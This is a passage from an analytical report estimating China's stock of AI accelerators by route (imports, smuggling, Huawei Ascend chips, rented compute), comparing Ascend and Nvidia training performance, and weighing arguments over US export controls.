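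The training estimate also comes to about 60 per cent, because one 910C at 30 per cent MFU does 0.61 times the work of an H100 at 40 per cent. The agreement is a coincidence, and Jin's comment cannot support the training estimate. The same reports said that Chinese chips were least reliable in long training runs.

### What a fair benchmark would need

All the Ascend training speeds above come from Huawei or from teams using its chips. These sources compare each run with an earlier version of the same run, so their figures measure progress in the software but not the gap between Ascend and Nvidia.

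*ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on training software written with AI, comes a little closer because it applies the same count of operations to H100 and Ascend runs. But the models had a billion parameters or fewer, and some sizes ran on only one of the chips. Results at that scale also can't show what happens when thousands of chips have to work together.

The research company SemiAnalysis publishes tests of many accelerators, but these measure how well the chips serve models, not how well they train them. Its article *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) also examines how Huawei's Ascend 950DT divides its time when running DeepSeek-V4. The article reports that AMD's MI355X became more than 100 times as fast at running that model within a month, because AMD's engineers replaced slow, general-purpose code. An early test of an Ascend chip could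 become outdated just as quickly.

In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300, a B300 in a rack-scale system, trains eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or 950DT. A rough check gives a somewhat lower ratio. The B300's FP8 rate is 4.9 times that of a 950DT in Huawei's 64-chip cabinet, and an MFU of 40 per cent for the B300 against 30 per cent for the 950DT raises the ratio to 6.5. The remaining difference could come from Huawei's clusters losing more time to failures, which is a plausible but untested assumption.

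A fair test would train the same model on the same tokens on each chip, let each side tune its software, and report total time, including restarts. It would need thousands of accelerators for at least several weeks. Outsiders with Ascend hardware can now run part of this test because Huawei has published its training code, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

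### Questions to ask about a training claim

1. Which chip was it? The 910B, 910C and 950 differ by a factor of two or more, and "domestic accelerator" may not mean Ascend at all.
2. How many took part in the run, and does the number count finished accelerators or dies? A company may own far more chips than it used for one model.
3. Which stage did they handle? The headline of Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, says more models are being trained on Chinese chips, but the Huawei engineer in the article discusses software for running them.
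4. Did the developer start from scratch? A model built on someone else's weights inherits pretraining that may have taken place on Nvidia hardware.
5. Who is reporting it? A developer's technical paper with step times is better evidence than a city government's announcement or an unnamed source.
6. What is the comparison? It could be an H100, an older Huawei chip, a simulation or the same cluster before tuning.

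*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes the Shenzhen run, which used about 1,000 910Cs for later training only, starting from DeepSeek's finished weights. The team that did the work reported the technical results, and the threefold gain in MFU is relative to the cluster's own untuned settings. An analyst can use the 34 per cent figure to estimate the speed of a well-tuned 910C cluster of about that size, but should not count DeepSeek-V4 as a model pretrained on Huawei chips.

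## Adding up the routes and comparing the total with what users need

At the end of 2025, China had accelerators equivalent to about 2 million H100s inside its borders, and Chinese companies rented the equivalent of about another million abroad. Additions in 2026 probably brought the total inside China to around 3.3 million. An analyst adding up the routes has to avoid counting the same chip under two of them, and can't add the ranges as if they were single numbers.

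### The ledger

The figures for 2025 combine ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful imports, Chinese-designed chips and rented computing with Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling.

| Route | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 30,000–90,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 120,000–480,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 750,000–1.1 million |
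| Total inside China | about 2.0 million | 1.5–3.0 million | 1.0–1.5 million |
| Rented abroad | about 1.0 million | 600,000–1.8 million | no clear change |

For 2026, the low figure for lawful imports includes only the H200s that large internet companies had reportedly received, and the high figure includes every H200 that Nvidia's revenue could account for. The range for Chinese-designed chips is Huawei's 600,000 to 900,000 H100e divided by its roughly 80 per cent share of domestic production.

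H20s make up almost half of the lawful imports in 2025. Among the Chinese-designed chips, Huawei accounts for about 700,000 H100e, and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, is second with 70,500. T-Head had sold about 470,000 chips, nearly three-quarters the number of Huawei's 910Cs, but its H100e total is low because each chip is about as slow at arithmetic as an H20.

Much of the stock is not H100-class. The H800s, 910Cs and smuggled chips come to about 1.3 million H100e. Most of the rest is H20s, 910Bs, older Nvidia chips and smaller Chinese designs.

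Rented computing needs its own line because Chinese companies don't own the chips. Network delays probably don't prevent them from using rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk suggests they probably do. Delay matters between the chips in a cluster, but not much between the cluster and a developer in Beijing who sends it programs and collects the results. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models on rented chips.

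### Chips that appear twice

The total already includes the dies that TSMC made for Huawei, because they are inside finished 910Bs and 910Cs. Adding the 2.9 million dies as a separate import would overcount by about 1 million H100e. These chips are also more accurately described as "Chinese-designed" than "Chinese-made".

The ledger leaves out the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing lets them in, the total inside China could rise by up to 600,000 H100e. Nvidia may have already booked some of them as sales, and the analyst would first have to subtract those from the 2026 figure to avoid counting them twice. James reports that licenses allowed Chinese companies up to 100,000 chips each, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Chips that a company runs there belong on a separate line for computing it owns abroad.

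Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's AI chips left out smuggled Nvidia chips until 30 April 2026. Adding the 660,000 for smuggled chips to a Chinese total downloaded after that date counts them twice.

The ledger also counts every chip that Chinese buyers acquired, including any that have since failed. If 5 per cent of the 2025 stock failed in 2026, China would lose 100,000 H100e, more than it gained from licensed H200s that year.

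### Combining ranges and medians

Adding the three high figures for 2025 gives 3.3 million H100e, but all three estimates would have to be far too low at once. If the errors are independent, a rough method is to square each range's distance from its central estimate, add the squares and take the square root. For the upper side, in thousands:

√(110² + 940² + 196²) = 966

The top of the range is therefore about 3.0 million, and the same method gives 1.5 million for the bottom. Smuggling causes nearly all the uncertainty on the upper side.

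ChinaTalk's range for its total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, matches the sums of its four low figures and its four high figures. The square-root method would narrow the range to about 2.2 to 4.0 million.

The medians of two estimates, unlike their averages, often don't add up to the median of their sum. In the earlier example, averaging two estimates that each had a median of 500,000 gave a median of 650,000, so their sum would have a median of 1.3 million, not 1 million. If the smuggling total follows a lognormal distribution, its average is about 750,000 H100e, above the median of 660,000. The range for Chinese-designed chips extends further down than up, which has the opposite effect. The two effects partly cancel, so 2.0 million is still a reasonable central estimate.

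### Checking the total

Including rented computing, the total is about 3.05 million H100e, compared with ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. This total doesn't independently confirm ChinaTalk's, because three of the four figures in it come from ChinaTalk. The whole difference comes from Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, also 2.8 million, looks like a better check because it starts from what China uses its chips for. Nick Corvino estimated that serving users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Dividing that by an assumed utilisation of 55 per cent gives 431,000 installed H100e, and adding a training pool of 128,000 brings the total to about 558,000. Corvino then divided this total by 20 per cent, an estimate of the share of all China's chips in use at a given moment, to reach 2.8 million.

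But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, so the last step allows for idleness a second time. Only the busy chips belong in that division. Corvino puts training at 298 million H100e-hours a year, which averages out to 34,000 H100e in constant use:

(237,000 + 34,000) ÷ 0.20 = about 1.4 million H100e

That is half the published figure. Corvino's range for the last step, 10 to 30 per cent, would give 0.9 to 2.7 million. The close match between ChinaTalk's two totals is therefore weak evidence for either.

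An official Chinese figure may be more useful. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's first article pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100e, which is within the ledger's range for chips inside China. It is also fairly close to the ledger's 1.36 million for lawful and Chinese-designed chips, which would make sense if officials left out smuggled ones. If the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only 0.8 million H100e, and the ledger's estimate is probably too high.

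### What the missing H200s did to the forecasts

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to about 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.3 H100e per B300, the central figure is about 740,000 H100e. He expected licensed H200s to provide most of this computing power.

| Source | Forecast share | Forecast (H100e) | Ledger for 2026 (H100e) |
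|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | about 60% | 440,000 | 30,000–90,000 |
| Huawei chips fabricated in China | about 25% | 185,000 | 600,000–900,000, including foreign dies |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends fabricated abroad through proxies | about 15% | 110,000 | 120,000–480,000, smuggled chips only |

H200 deliveries were at most about a fifth of what Grunewald expected. That shortfall alone would cut the forecast's total roughly in half. The ledger's total for the year is still higher than the forecast, mainly because its figure for Huawei is several times Grunewald's. About 375,000 H100e of Huawei's expected output comes from the 950PR, whose slower memory avoids the shortage that Grunewald thought would hold Huawei back.

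Estimates of the effect of H200 sales also depend on how much computing China manufactures itself. IFP wrote in March that a million H200s would give Chinese developers about four times as much computing as China could manufacture in 2026, which implies domestic output of about 250,000 H100e. If domestic output is closer to 1.1 million H100e, the same sales would nearly double the year's new supply.

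Nvidia's August guidance was a poor forecast, because it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter and Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there. Its November guidance again left out licensed Hopper sales, but AsiaOne reported that shipments had also stopped this time. The halt in shipments is a better reason than the guidance to add nothing to the total for the rest of the year.

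The RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese companies ordered won't close the gap quickly either. Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026). That would be 150,000 to 300,000 cards, or at most 45,000 to 90,000 H100e.

### How much computing different users need

A company with 100,000 H100e in one cluster, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, can perform

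100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds = about 3 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about 30 times the training compute of Pangu Ultra or LongCat 2.0, the largest runs on Chinese chips with enough published detail to calculate. It is a little less than xAI's Grok 4, a leading American model of 2025, would need. Grunewald estimated that 320,000 B300s could handle about six runs on that scale at once, or roughly 120,000 H100e for each.

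Frontier training runs have grown since then. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the compute they use has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, 120,000 H100e would grow to about 500,000 in a year.

| Use | H100e needed | Share of 3.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| One university's purchase in October 2026 | 2 | – |
| Small research or military laboratory | dozens to hundreds | up to 0.03% |
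| DeepSeek-V3's reported training run, in 58 days | 2,000 | 0.06% |
| A run of 10²⁵ operations, in 90 days | 3,300 | 0.1% |
| A run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, in 90 days | 100,000 | 3% |
| A run one year of growth beyond Grok 4 | about 500,000 | 15% |

The university bought two H200 cards, according to the procurement record that EconoTimes cites. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800-hours for V3, but Corvino thinks Chinese developers have reasons to understate such figures. He raises the figure by half, which would mean 3,000 chips instead of 2,000.

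A laboratory with 64 H100s could train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1.5 trillion tokens in a month at 40 per cent utilisation. It could also adapt an existing open-weight model in much less time, or use the chips for simulations. Sixty-four H100s provide about one ten-thousandth of the estimated smuggled computing power. Even if enforcement cut smuggling by 90 per cent, enough would remain to supply about 1,000 such laboratories, although each would probably pay more.

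A report that a military institute obtained 50 chips is therefore evidence that enforcement failed to stop that buyer, but not that China can train a frontier model.

### A national total is not a cluster

Corvino's estimate of training demand covers about 20 organisations: five major AI companies, ten mid-sized ones and five connected to the state or military. If they divided the training pool of 128,000 H100e equally, each would have 6,400. At 40 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one organisation 15 months. The same run would take 23 days on the whole pool in one cluster, or somewhat longer given the lower utilisation of a cluster that size.

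Ownership is much more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the AI computing it tracked worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total alone at about 5 million H100e, more than twice the central estimate for all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts the computing available to OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100e. OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training.

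Concentration also made large H200 sales controversial. McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026 and four companies divided them equally. Each would have 750,000, nearly three times as many as xAI's Colossus data centre, which McGuire describes as the largest then operating.

Far fewer chips arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August. That is too few for frontier training, but 10,000 could complete a run the size of LongCat 2.0 in about a month.

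### Whether to tighten the controls or sell more chips

McGuire makes a strong case for keeping the controls. He thinks China matches or exceeds the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, so computing power is the main American advantage left. He assumed Huawei would make 1 to 2 million accelerators in 2026, with about 3 or 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power. Selling China 3 million H200s would have given it more computing power in one year than he thought it could produce annually until 2028 or 2029.

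Epoch AI's later estimate that Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's supports the comparison, as does growth elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, triple the level a year earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the world would end 2026 with more than 50 million H100e. China's share, not counting rentals, would fall from about 10 per cent to 6 per cent even though its own stock grew by nearly two-thirds.

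There is also good evidence that Chinese companies lack chips more than money. McGuire says American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and blames the shortage of chips. The difference could have other causes, such as lower revenue. But the orders described in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) show that three companies were ready to spend heavily even on weaker cards. Unofficial buyers were also paying 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, or about $110,000 per chip. That is four times the $27,000 Nvidia reportedly asked for a licensed H200, although the server price includes other parts.

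Some of McGuire's evidence is weaker. He credits DeepSeek's researchers with a 60 per cent figure for the 910C that came from Yuchen Jin and can't be tested. His forecast that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027 relies on a Huawei roadmap that the company has since accelerated. A gap in chips also doesn't translate directly into a gap between models, because Chinese developers can rent chips abroad and improve their algorithms.

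Nvidia calls the controls outdated. Part of the case for selling China more chips is that a shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese developers to improve CANN. Huawei also gains customers and revenue that it can invest in better chips. The change in market share, the growing number of CANN developers and Huawei's price increases fit this argument. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them, so more sales would probably preserve some of their dependence on those chips.

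Legal sales may also displace smuggling. Epoch AI notes that demand for gray-market chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025. But Beijing soon restricted H20 imports, so there was little time to observe the effect.

The main weakness of the argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. When Nvidia lost a sale in 2026, Huawei still lacked the memory to build another 950DT. More H200s would therefore have added to China's computing power that year without taking many sales from Huawei. The argument is stronger for 2028 or later, when memory may be less scarce and Huawei's software will have had more users.

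American sales seem able to preserve China's dependence only in the work for which Beijing still allows Nvidia chips, mainly training. Beijing was still withholding approval for large H200 imports 11 months after President Trump agreed to sell them. This suggests that Chinese officials really do want to protect domestic chipmakers, whereas McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips.

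Rented computing is the largest target for tighter controls, at about 1 million H100e. Keeping the Hong Kong stockpile out of the mainland would deny China up to 600,000, and stopping all smuggling would have denied it 120,000 to 480,000 in 2026. Cutting off smuggled memory in 2025 and 2026 would have reduced Huawei's 2026 output by about 160,000. These amounts can't simply be added, because a company that loses access to rented chips will try to buy smuggled ones or Ascends instead.
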